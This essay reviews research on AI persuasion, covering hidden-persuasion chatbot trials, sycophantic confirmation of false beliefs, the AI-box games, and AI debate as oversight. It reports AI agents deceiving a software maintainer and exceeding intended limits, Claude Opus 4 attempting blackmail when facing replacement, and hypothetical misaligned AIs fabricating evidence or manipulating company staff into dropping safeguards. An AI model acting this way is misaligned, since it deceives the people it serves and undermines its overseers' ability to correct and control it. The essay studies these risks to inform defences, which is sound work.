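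The conditions were also very unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block misuse. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a set-up mistake led the agent to believe it could not complete the task without exceeding the intended limits, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood they were dealing with real people, or to what extent they believed the situation was a fictional test.

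Even so, this is better evidence of autonomy than the matplotlib case, because AISI designed the exercise and could examine records of what the agents did. AISI reports that it never told the agents to deceive anyone and that the deception came from their persistence at the task. That makes it more believable that Rathbun acted without orders, although the two incidents involved different set-ups and possibly different models.

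AISI's explanation is that the agent was trying to get past a maintainer who stood in the way of its goal, which requires no anger or desire for revenge. Rathbun's attack may have had a similar motive, since Rathbun demanded that matplotlib judge the code and not the coder. If so, a hostile tone is a poor way to recognise a dangerous agent. Shambaugh knew at once that he was under attack, but someone an agent is deceiving may see only a reasonable request.

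## How much of this happens in ordinary use?

Most of the evidence on persuasion comes from experiments in which researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject with an AI and told the AI which side to take. In ordinary use, a person may never mention the subject, the AI may have no side to argue, and the person can close the window at any time.

A chatbot that promotes a view in unrelated conversations is easy to spot. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to influence its users would presumably be subtler, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested how much a subtler attempt could achieve.

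### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, researchers built a chatbot on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, of whom 4,423 enrolled and 3,160 took part in the main experiment. Participants could give the new chatbot a summary of their preferences from the one they already used. For the first four weeks they did paid tasks with it, such as planning a trip, and came to trust it slightly more.

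The researchers then randomly divided the participants into three groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was supposed to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation had already touched on a related topic, such as jobs or taxes. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without these instructions. The remaining 632 did too, but in the final survey they also talked once with an AI that openly argued against their view. The researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week.

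UBI should have been a favourable subject for the chatbot. American politicians rarely discuss it, so many people have no firm opinion on it, and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. AI companies may also have an interest in promoting it as a response to jobs lost to AI.

Even so, after five weeks the chatbot had mentioned UBI to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and put suggested topics about the economy and personal finance on its home page. They did this for all three groups, to keep the comparison fair. By the end, 60% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. The researchers estimate that reaching this share without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks. Only 44% of the group had a conversation in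 which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side.

| Measure of change towards the AI's side | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Attitude to UBI (points on a five-point scale) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Support for or opposition to paying $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote (pp) | 1 | 21 |

The effect of the hidden arguments was barely distinguishable from zero on the attitude scale and indistinguishable from zero on the yes-or-no measure. The weekly surveys showed no detectable effect in any week and no sign that one was building over time.

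The timing of the comparison favours the open conversation, because participants rated UBI immediately after it but had met most of the hidden arguments days or weeks before the final survey. The researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the hidden arguments had such a small effect, so nobody knows how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

### Why the hidden arguments did so little

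The shortage of openings explains only part of the gap. Being in the hidden-persuasion group raised a person's chance of receiving at least one argument for the AI's side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that figure gives the approximate effect on the people who actually received one:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

That is twice the average effect but only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Timing may explain some of the remaining gap. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey, the same calculation gives 0.14 SD, although these people were not randomly selected.

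The arguments were also weak. The sentences naming UBI typically totalled 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Having more persuasive conversations didn't seem to increase the effect. The third of participants whose earlier chats suggested the most openings had about 1.9 such conversations each, and the third with the fewest openings had about 0.8, but the first group was no more persuaded. This is consistent with the experiments in which AI was most persuasive when it gave long replies full of claims.

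Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller trial on the same platform, in which they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They gave it hidden instructions either to argue that social media are good for mental health or to give a balanced account. People who talked to the one-sided version ended up 0.17 SD more favourable to social media than those who talked to the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks and undetectable after nine. Hidden instructions can thus have a moderate effect when the person is already discussing the subject, even if they have very little effect when the chatbot only mentions it as an aside.

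Some participants in the main experiment noticed the bias. Compared with people who had the unmodified chatbot, those in the hidden-persuasion group rated theirs 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for trying to persuade them, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial deterrent, but it looks weak because people trusted the biased chatbot about as much and used it about as often. Participants also knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, which most users of a commercial product would not expect.

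### The public and the person who argues

People seldom discuss any particular political question with a chatbot, so an experiment that gives everyone a persuasive conversation overstates how much the average user's opinions are likely to move. On the researchers' platform, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%. Velez and colleagues also cite an Anthropic analysis that found about 0.5% of American users' conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections.

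This is much less reassuring for someone who chooses to argue. They have already raised the subject and are paying attention, which the hidden chatbot had trouble getting people to do, so their situation is closer to the open conversation. It isn't identical, because an ordinary chatbot has no instructions to oppose them and may well give way. But if an operator has instructed it to argue for one side, the 0.17 SD from the social media trial is probably a better guide than the 0.034.

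A tiny average effect can also include large effects on a few people. Suppose one user in eleven has a single open dispute and moves by 0.36 SD, while nobody else moves. The average shift across all users would be about 0.033 SD, almost the same as the shift that eight weeks of hidden arguments produced.

It is unknown whether people who seek disputes would move by 0.36 SD, because the researchers assigned participants to the open conversation instead of letting them choose it. People who bring up politics with a chatbot are probably more interested in politics than most, and Velez and colleagues expect them to be harder to persuade. The open conversation seemed less persuasive to people with stronger views, but that result depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Someone who starts an argument might, however, already have doubts. Many disputes with chatbots are about facts, purchases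 or quarrels, and this experiment provides no evidence about those.

One experiment tested AI on people who had gone looking for an argument. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to run accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The accounts seem to have been more persuasive than about 98% of the forum's users. Nobody had paid the readers to read the arguments, but they thought they were arguing with people, and the accounts lied about themselves, in one case by posing as a rape victim. This deception made the experiment unethical, and it also means we can't tell how much of the persuasion came from the arguments and how much from the invented experiences.

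Disagreeing silently may be no safer than arguing. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person and others that they were talking to an AI. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and changed their views more. In pilot studies, many people said that an AI can't really hold an opinion or that its position is fixed, which would make arguing with it seem pointless.

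The finding may not apply to more serious subjects. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued about immigration and introduced itself as either a human or an AI. The introduction made no difference to how much people's views changed.

### The sceptics' case

Simon and Tadepalli both accept that AI is persuasive in experiments but doubt that this matters as much elsewhere. Their main argument is that the experiments don't test whether an AI can get people's attention. The AI that beat champion debaters, for example, never had to persuade anyone to start talking to it.

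In their 2025 experiments, Chen and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot was about as persuasive as watching a campaign video. On immigration, for example, the chatbot moved people 0.36 points on a five-point scale and a video of a teacher moved them 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. Including the cost of getting people to take part, the researchers estimated that a campaign would spend $48 to $74 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

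The chatbot is cheaper, but a campaign can't easily reach more people with it. An advertiser can pay to show a video to millions of people, most of whom would ignore an invitation to debate immigration with a machine. That study tested older models, and in the 2026 comparison of seven newer ones, AI conversations were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. The cost per persuaded voter has probably fallen as a result, but campaigns still have to get people to talk to the chatbot.

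Some campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters before the American midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the chatbots base their messages on material the campaign has approved and can hold thousands of conversations a day. One candidate who used them, the West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi, called himself "personally pretty against AI". According to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting business expected the technology to be revolutionary, while others thought texts were a limited and annoying tool with or without AI.

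Tadepalli reports figures from one campaign that support the second group. Only 1.7% of the voters the campaign targeted replied to the chatbot, and of those, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.

Tadepalli also looks for effects on the election as a whole. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending. If the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

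Foreign propaganda has done no better. OpenAI's first report on covert influence campaigns that used ChatGPT covered five campaigns, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Many campaigns had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in studies does not translate to the real world.

Another reason to expect smaller effects in politics is that, during a campaign, an AI's arguments compete with advertisements, news reports, friends and perhaps a rival campaign's AI. Velez and colleagues therefore expect hidden persuasion to have even less effect in a prominent election than it did on UBI.

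### Would anyone notice?

The sceptics have good evidence against the claim that AI conversations are already moving elections by several points. Smaller effects would be invisible in the data they use. Take the texting campaign, and suppose generously that the chatbot moved everyone who replied as much as the open conversation about UBI did, changing the votes of 21 in every 100:

1.7% × 21% ≈ 0.36%

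That is fewer than four voters for every 1,000 the campaign targeted. If only the people who stayed for an hour were affected, it would be fewer than one. Nobody could detect a change that small in an election where the polls were wrong by four points. The results are consistent both with a chatbot that has no effect on anyone and with one that is highly persuasive to the few people who talk to it.

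Spending on AI-generated advertisements isn't evidence of how persuasive AI is in conversation, because a viewer can't argue with a video. Nobody can know how Republicans would have done without the advertisements either, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. OpenAI could report only the propaganda operations it had caught, and one that passed for genuine opinion might have been harder to catch.

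Small shifts can be hard to detect even in a controlled experiment. Velez and colleagues randomly assigned the 2,566 people in their main comparison and questioned them repeatedly, but could only just distinguish an effect of 0.034 standard deviations from zero. They point out that an effect this small could still matter in a close election. An outside observer with no control group would almost certainly miss it.

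Linch considers the same conflict between laboratory and real-world evidence and gives more weight to the real-world evidence. Linch's best guess is that current AI is between a typical person and a typical professional at persuasion. That is reasonable under Linch's definition of persuasion, which includes winning attention and building relationships, but it may be too low for an AI whose user is already arguing with it.

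Studying elections would also miss most of the harm that a dispute with a chatbot can do. If a chatbot talks a buyer into a bad car or agrees with a user that a friend deserves no apology, the harm won't show up in polls, and finding it requires looking at conversations.

### Persuasion without instructions

Chatbots use persuasive language even when nobody asks them to. For *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The opening questions came from 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and things people wanted explained. Another AI played the user in 15 styles, some of them argumentative. The researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible in half of the conversations and gave them only minimal instructions in the other half.

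All but three of 7,657 AI replies to Reddit posts, written with minimal instructions, contained at least one of the 40 persuasive techniques on the researchers' list. Of the AI replies, 68.9% appealed to logic and 34.3% used framing, which means presenting a matter in a particular light. Among 372 popular human replies to the same posts, 63.4% contained a technique and 22.6% appealed to logic. People more often appealed to negative emotions or described their own experience.

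The near-universal rate is less alarming than it sounds, because the list counts ordinary helpful replies as persuasion. These include encouraging someone who is depressed and appealing to logic, which a chatbot will probably do when it explains why the sky is blue. Longer replies also have more room for techniques and, as with the consultants, finding a technique doesn't show that it worked. No real users took part, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models under test, supplied the labels.

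The more useful result is how replies changed when the chatbot was instructed to persuade. Appeals to logic rose to 77.4% and framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, while encouraging the user to reflect on the question fell from about 21% of replies to 3.7%. An ordinary chatbot and one instructed to persuade may both give plenty of reasons, but the ordinary one is more likely to encourage the user to think the question over.

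The simulated user's behavior made little difference to the mix of techniques. An argumentative user got much the same appeals to logic as a curious one.

### Signs of harm in real conversations

The largest study of real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions. They examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude over about a week in December 2025. They used AI models to classify the conversations, so that no person had to read them, and looked for three ways a conversation could leave someone worse off. The person might come to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that aren't their own, or act against their own values.

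Each conversation received a rating of none, mild, moderate or severe for each risk. For false beliefs, the rating is mild if the AI fails to correct a wrong statistic, moderate if it endorses a questionable belief, and severe if it confirms a delusion or invents information. The ratings describe what could happen to the user, and the researchers looked separately for signs that it had happened, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

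| Risk | Example of a severe case | Severe cases (% of conversations) | Signs that the harm occurred (% of conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms that a government plot is real | 0.076 | 0.048 |
| Distorted moral judgements | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 0.01 to 0.1 | None detected |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.018 |

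The last column also includes cases that began with a moderate rating, so it isn't a share of the severe cases. The figures in it are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets taking Claude's advice may never return to say so.

A rate of 0.076% is about one conversation in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, which the researchers consider a conservative figure for a popular chatbot, that would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. The risk to an individual is harder to work out because severe cases are almost certainly concentrated among certain users. Both the risks and the signs of actual harm were more common when the user was in distress, was strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. If severe cases were spread at random, someone who had ten conversations a week would have roughly a one in three chance of at least one in a year.

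Rates also varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating for at least one of the risks. The rate was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A low overall rate is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who uses a chatbot mainly to discuss a marriage or an illness.

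In the cases of distorted belief, Claude most often agreed with what the user already thought, and seldom won an argument. The next most common problem was unjustified precision about things nobody could know, and inventing false information was rarer. Users typically looked for confirmation and built on it, and most of the patterns that Sharma and colleagues identified grew worse as the conversation went on, much as in the delusional chat logs. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

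The classification is approximate. More than 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so the AI could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. The first stage of screening missed about a tenth of the conversations that mattered. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not follow a user whose beliefs changed over several months. The rates may differ for other companies' chatbots.

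In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those rated moderate or severe received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released new models that month, but the researchers can't tell whether they caused the increase. The kinds of people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters.

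## What changes if the AI is far more capable and has aims of its own?

The chatbots in these studies argued for a side because someone told them to, or agreed with users because of how developers trained them. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, would pick its own side and might have reason to hide it. If it also argued far better than any person, refusing to talk to it at all might be the safest policy. People debated this possibility long before chatbots could argue well, and the best-known evidence is a game from 2002.

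### The AI-box games

One popular plan for containing a dangerously intelligent AI was to seal it in a computer that could only exchange text with its programmers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, thought it would persuade them to release it. When people told him that nothing an AI said could make them do so, he offered to play the AI and let them try to resist.

Yudkowsky has published the rules of his AI-box experiments but not the conversations. He played the AI, and the other player was the gatekeeper, who alone could let the AI out of its box. They typed to each other in private for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky paid the gatekeeper if the AI was still in the box at the end. Nathan Russell, who played for $10 in March 2002, and David McFadzean, who played for $20 that July, both let the AI out.

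The rules he later wrote up ban real bribes and threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. Gatekeepers can refuse for any reason or none, as long as they keep talking. Other rules help the AI. Its player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, so if the AI hands over a cure for cancer, its player can say the cure works. The gatekeeper can't consult a real friend or take a real week to think.

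In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports playing three more games after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. He says of his method only that he used no clever trick and "just did it the hard way". He also argues that people who can't imagine an argument that would convince them have shown only that they haven't thought of one yet.

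Both players had to keep everything except the outcome secret. Yudkowsky wanted this because anyone who read the winning argument would say it wouldn't have worked on them. The secrecy suited his aim of shaking people's confidence, but it makes the games poor evidence. Outsiders can't tell whether his winning arguments would sway someone guarding a real AI or only work in a game where giving in costs $10. Three wins in five games is also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

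Other people have played since. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes two wins by Tuxedage, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, who wins by keeping the AI in. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a gatekeeper's defeat. Such reports can't be used to estimate a success rate either, because a gatekeeper who loses unexpectedly has more reason to write about the game than one who simply refuses throughout. If the reports are honest, they do show that even a human can persuade some people who feel sure they can't be persuaded.

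### Barnes's case and her second thoughts

*Risks from AI persuasion*, which Beth Barnes wrote in the days of GPT-3, draws heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman and lists the box games among its evidence. Barnes, who has also researched how people could supervise powerful AI, argues that an AI could be at least as persuasive as the most charismatic people are when they have plenty of time with someone and plenty of information about them. Time may matter more than skill, since canvassers and advertisements have small effects on people's politics while a spouse probably has a large one. An AI companion could spend as much time with each person as a spouse does.

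Barnes estimated the chance that each of three systems would become feasible at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods:

- 15% for an AI that warns people it may lie and still, about half the time, leaves them trusting it above other sources for the next few days
- 30% for a companion that has about an even chance of forming a bond with a given user within months, and then influences their opinions as much as a charismatic partner would
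- 30% for an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that about half of users also turn to it when they can't check the answer

Barnes called these numbers "very made-up" and gave reasons for doubting that extreme persuasion is possible. Our ancestors competed to manipulate each other, so evolution should have left few easy ways to control a person. MKUltra, an American programme that looked for such methods, had little success. People with certain brain injuries believe absurd things with complete conviction, but it seems much harder to give someone a particular belief. Barnes suspects that an AI wouldn't need to do this, because it could persuade people to trust it and then to come back before the effect wore off.

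In a note at the top of the post, Barnes says she had focused too much on whether dangerous persuasion would arrive before misaligned AI that can plan. She is unsure whether to treat persuasion as a separate threat, as one example of the difficulty of making AI do what people want, or as one of many ways the world may change. She thinks the bigger risk may come from AI that is aligned in some narrow sense but still distorts how people work out what to believe and value.

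An AI could lead people to a mistaken conclusion without any hidden aim. Suppose a company trains an AI in moral philosophy by asking philosophers to rate its arguments. The training rewards arguments that philosophers find convincing, and nobody has an answer key to check whether they are also correct. The AI might then argue for a mistaken conclusion in good faith and persuade people to accept it.

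### The argument against listening

The case for refusing to argue with a much more capable AI has four steps:

1. The AI could find convincing arguments for false conclusions as well as for true ones.
2. The person listening could not tell these arguments from sound ones.
3. Being convinced would therefore be weak evidence that the AI was right.
4. Listening would bring danger and little information, so it is better not to argue.

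Current AI can already argue convincingly for some falsehoods. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o moved undecided people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from one. A more capable system would not necessarily be able to argue convincingly for every falsehood. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 post, concedes that such systems probably couldn't convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. But a misaligned AI would gain more from convincing people of false answers to questions on which honest people can disagree, such as whether a colleague is loyal or a safety test is necessary.

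The evidence that listeners can't tell good arguments from bad is stronger, at least for subjects they don't know. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject. When a single AI, Claude Opus 4.5, then argued for one of the two, people's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Because the AI defended the true statement in some conversations and the false one in others, its arguments didn't help people overall.

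Style can also sway people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate between two AIs about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, extra length or logical fallacies, or to build the case around facts mentioned early on. These changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary jargon or padding may have less effect. The study was too small to establish an effect for any one of the four techniques.

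However, listeners don't always have to judge an argument by how it sounds. A computer can check a formal proof, and the car buyer can look up what similar cars sold for. The second step of the argument therefore applies mainly when no such check exists, or when the AI also controls the sources a person would check.

### What being convinced is worth

Being convinced by an AI is evidence that a claim is true only if the AI convinces people of false claims less often than true ones. Suppose it can convince people of 95% of the true claims it argues for and 90% of the false ones. Being convinced then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06. If the AI argues for true and false claims equally often, the probability rises from 50% to only about 51%.

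But most advisers argue for true claims far more often than false ones. If 95% of the claims this AI makes are true, a person who hears one should be 95% confident in it before hearing any reasons. Being convinced by the reasons still adds almost nothing to that confidence. So the argument against listening gives people good reason to distrust the feeling of being convinced, but not to ignore the AI's answer.

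Suppose someone gets 700 of 1,000 decisions right alone and 950 right by following an AI. If they ignore the AI, they make 250 more mistakes. Suppose also that one of the AI's 50 wrong answers is a deliberate lie. Ignoring the AI is then worthwhile only if that lie would do more harm than about 250 ordinary mistakes. A lie about the price of a used car is unlikely to do that much harm, but a lie that persuaded a company to remove the safeguards on a powerful AI could.

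The AI's record is less reassuring if it has aims of its own. It might give honest advice on 999 matters out of 1,000, either because it had no stake in them or because honesty would earn trust, and then lie about the one that mattered to it. A user who estimated its accuracy from past advice would then make the largest error on the most important decision. Disregarding the AI's advice is therefore sound for a small number of decisions with very high stakes, but as a general rule it would mean losing too much good advice.

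### An adviser who chooses the evidence

Refusing to argue also works only if people know when the AI is trying to persuade them. The 2026 post argues that a powerful misaligned AI would act less like a timeshare salesman and more like a trusted adviser who chooses what people see.

Its main example is a busy politician whose AI has often made surprising claims that turned out to be true. The politician once ignored its concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI reports that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining the politician. Over the next month, the chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been strangely absent, a think-tank report criticizes the adviser's record, and constituents email about an issue the adviser had said to ignore. The AI fabricated the report and some of the emails. When the politician asks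 for evidence against the accusation, the AI supplies the weakest it can find.

A far more capable AI with aims of its own could make a false accusation that looks just like the good advice it gave before. It would probably often not need to lie, because it could highlight some evidence and leave out the rest. Giannouris and colleagues found that current models already do a mild version of this, writing one-sided summaries when an operator gives them a goal.

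The story depends on the pessimistic assumptions that the AI outperforms people at every job they can do remotely, is trying hard to spread particular falsehoods, and operates in a government that has taken no precautions. AI systems may also cooperate with one another. The author defends the story against three objections.

One objection is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for it to have this much influence. The author replies that they are adopting it quickly, citing the American defence secretary's announcement in January 2026 that xAI's Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. This answers the objection about access, but using an AI to summarise documents is very different from letting it decide whom to trust. A commenter on the post adds a British example, in which police banned Israeli football fans from a match partly because of an earlier visit that an AI had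 invented. Officials evidently do sometimes act on AI output without checking it, though in this case the error was discovered and the police chief apologised.

Another objection is that people are stubborn, especially when they have a reason not to believe something. The author replies that people tend to believe what they have an incentive to believe, and that a very useful AI gives them a strong incentive to trust it. The quiz experiments with Claude and DeepSeek partly support this. People followed the AI less after catching it arguing for a wrong answer, so an AI that was almost never caught would probably keep their trust. The reply is less convincing about the politician's own adviser. Someone who has worked closely with a person for years has evidence about them that didn't come from the AI, and the accusation threatens a relationship they value.

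The last objection is that the truth will come out because the people harmed by a lie will speak up. The author doubts that anyone would listen, and cites how long tobacco executives went on claiming that smoking was safe. But those executives had a financial reason to say so, whether or not they believed it, and most people eventually learned the truth. The author argues more convincingly that an AI that filters the politician's messages could hide a correction or summarise it unfairly. In the conspiracy experiments, false beliefs were easy to remove once another AI had rebutted them, but the politician might not get to see a rebuttal.

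A commenter makes the more basic criticism that human experts who advise governments often have aims of their own and exaggerate the threats their field studies, yet democracies survive them. The author answers that an AI could be the politician's assistant, adviser and news filter at once, and could influence everyone else in the office too. The commenter then agrees that people would be tempted to defer to a sufficiently capable AI on every question of strategy, but thinks it is misleading to call this persuasion, since they would defer mainly because the AI is competent.

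A politician who reads the AI's summaries every morning is exposed to its influence even if they never argue with it. Arguing with it daily may be fairly safe for a politician who has other sources of information.

### Persuading an AI company's staff

Besides politicians, a misaligned AI might want to influence employees of the company that built it, because they decide what it can access and which safeguards it runs under. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI working inside such a company would probably try to manipulate staff, that it would probably succeed unless the company had defences designed for this, and that the result could be catastrophic. The paper's definition of manipulation is broader than that of El-Sayed and colleagues, and includes bribery, threats and arguments that seem perfectly rational.

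The evidence that an AI would try to manipulate or coerce people includes Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, which attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. Simulations can't establish how often a model would do this in real use, but the UK AI Security Institute has since reported a real case in which an AI agent tried to manipulate a software maintainer.

That maintainer refused, and there is less evidence that an attempt would succeed. Dassanayake and colleagues rely partly on studies in which AI persuaded strangers about politics, and they thought 2025 models were unlikely to be capable of an advanced attack. An employee with security training and colleagues to consult should be harder to persuade. But an AI would have months to earn the staff's trust, and might gradually convince a whole team that its safety rules were slowing important work. The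 researchers point out that a company would find it much harder to reverse a change in its staff's values than to patch a technical flaw.

Dassanayake and colleagues want companies to make an explicit case that their staff are safe from manipulation by an AI before using it internally. A company could argue that the AI isn't capable of manipulating its staff, that its safeguards would catch an attempt in time, or that the AI wouldn't try. The first argument will fail as models improve. They admit that current methods can't show that a capable AI wouldn't try, partly because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

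### Does persuasion have a ceiling?

All these arguments assume that AI can become much more persuasive than it is now. Human persuasiveness is clearly not the limit, because AI has already overtaken the debaters and canvassers. But its lead depended on replying quickly and at length, with many claims.

An advantage based on volume can't grow indefinitely, because people have to read what the AI writes. The figures that Hackenburg and colleagues report allow a rough estimate. With about 12 claims per conversation, the AI was 4.2 percentage points less persuasive than with about 37. If every doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, as their logarithmic scale implies, each doubling is worth:

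4.2 ÷ log₂(37 ÷ 12) ≈ 2.6 points

Ten times as many claims would add about 8.6 points. But the AI would have to write around 17,600 words instead of 1,760, which would take 70 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and few people would read it all. The estimate also assumes that the number of claims caused the whole difference, although the AI's speed and word count changed too.

A smarter AI might instead make better use of each claim. If long lists of claims work because one of them happens to suit the reader, an AI that could predict which one might achieve with a single claim what now takes 37, and it would become more persuasive as it understood people better. If long lists work mainly by giving the impression of a strong case, extra intelligence would help much less. Tailoring arguments helped only a little in the 2025 political experiments, but this is weak evidence that it can't help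 much more, since the models knew so little about the people they were talking to.

A ceiling on an AI's persuasive ability might not offer much protection. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that someone who seeks power through other people can take a "portfolio approach", trying many people and backing those who make progress. An AI that could persuade only one person in 50 might still find someone to help it if it could approach enough people.

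Each failed attempt also risks exposure, however. Suppose the AI succeeds with a share *s* of the people it approaches, and a share *r* of those who refuse report it, which ends the campaign. Its chance of succeeding before anyone reports it is:

*s* ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*)

With *s* at 2% and *r* at 10%, that is about 17%. Doubling the AI's persuasiveness raises it to 29%, while doubling the share of people who report an attempt lowers it to 9%. So the danger depends as much on whether people notice and report an attempt as on how persuasive the AI is. An AI that everyone trusts as an adviser is more worrying than a more persuasive one that people are wary of, because hardly anyone would think there was something to report.

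### Two AIs and a human judge

A person who can't find the flaw in an AI's argument might get help from a second AI. In AI debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs defend opposing answers and a human judge decides which is right. Each AI has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The debaters can keep narrowing their disagreement until it depends on a point simple enough for the judge to check.

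Debate seems to help people more than a single adviser does. When Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Some of that gain may be drift back towards 50%, since these judges started less accurate than those who heard a single AI, but they also finished about nine points ahead of that group. An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found that debate raised accuracy by 6.9%, while a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

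Debate is less reliable when a weaker AI replaces the human judge. In tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

The main difficulty with debate arises when an argument is too long to check. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the problem of obfuscated arguments, after experiments with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to say which of a thousand steps is wrong. To the judge, "there must be a mistake somewhere" sounds like a losing debater's excuse. Their summary, reproduced in BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, says they had no solution.

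Researchers have since found partial ones. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, propose rules that penalise arguments in which everything depends on a few small points. Suppose one AI, Alice, says that a claim is true because most of the published papers on it are sound and support it. She says that two-thirds of them do. If she is wrong about the claim, at most half really do, so she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Her opponent, Bob, picks at random one of the papers she has counted as supporting the claim. His chance of picking one she has misdescribed is at least:

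1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4

A few random checks will probably expose Alice. But if she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rules, he can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses.

Each paper may need its own debate, so Bob's chance of finding an error shrinks with every level. After three levels, it could be as low as 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 64. At those odds, he would need about 190 repetitions to have a 95% chance of catching Alice at least once. If each of the three levels had 99 parts, checking everything would mean examining 970,299 points. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters under these rules.

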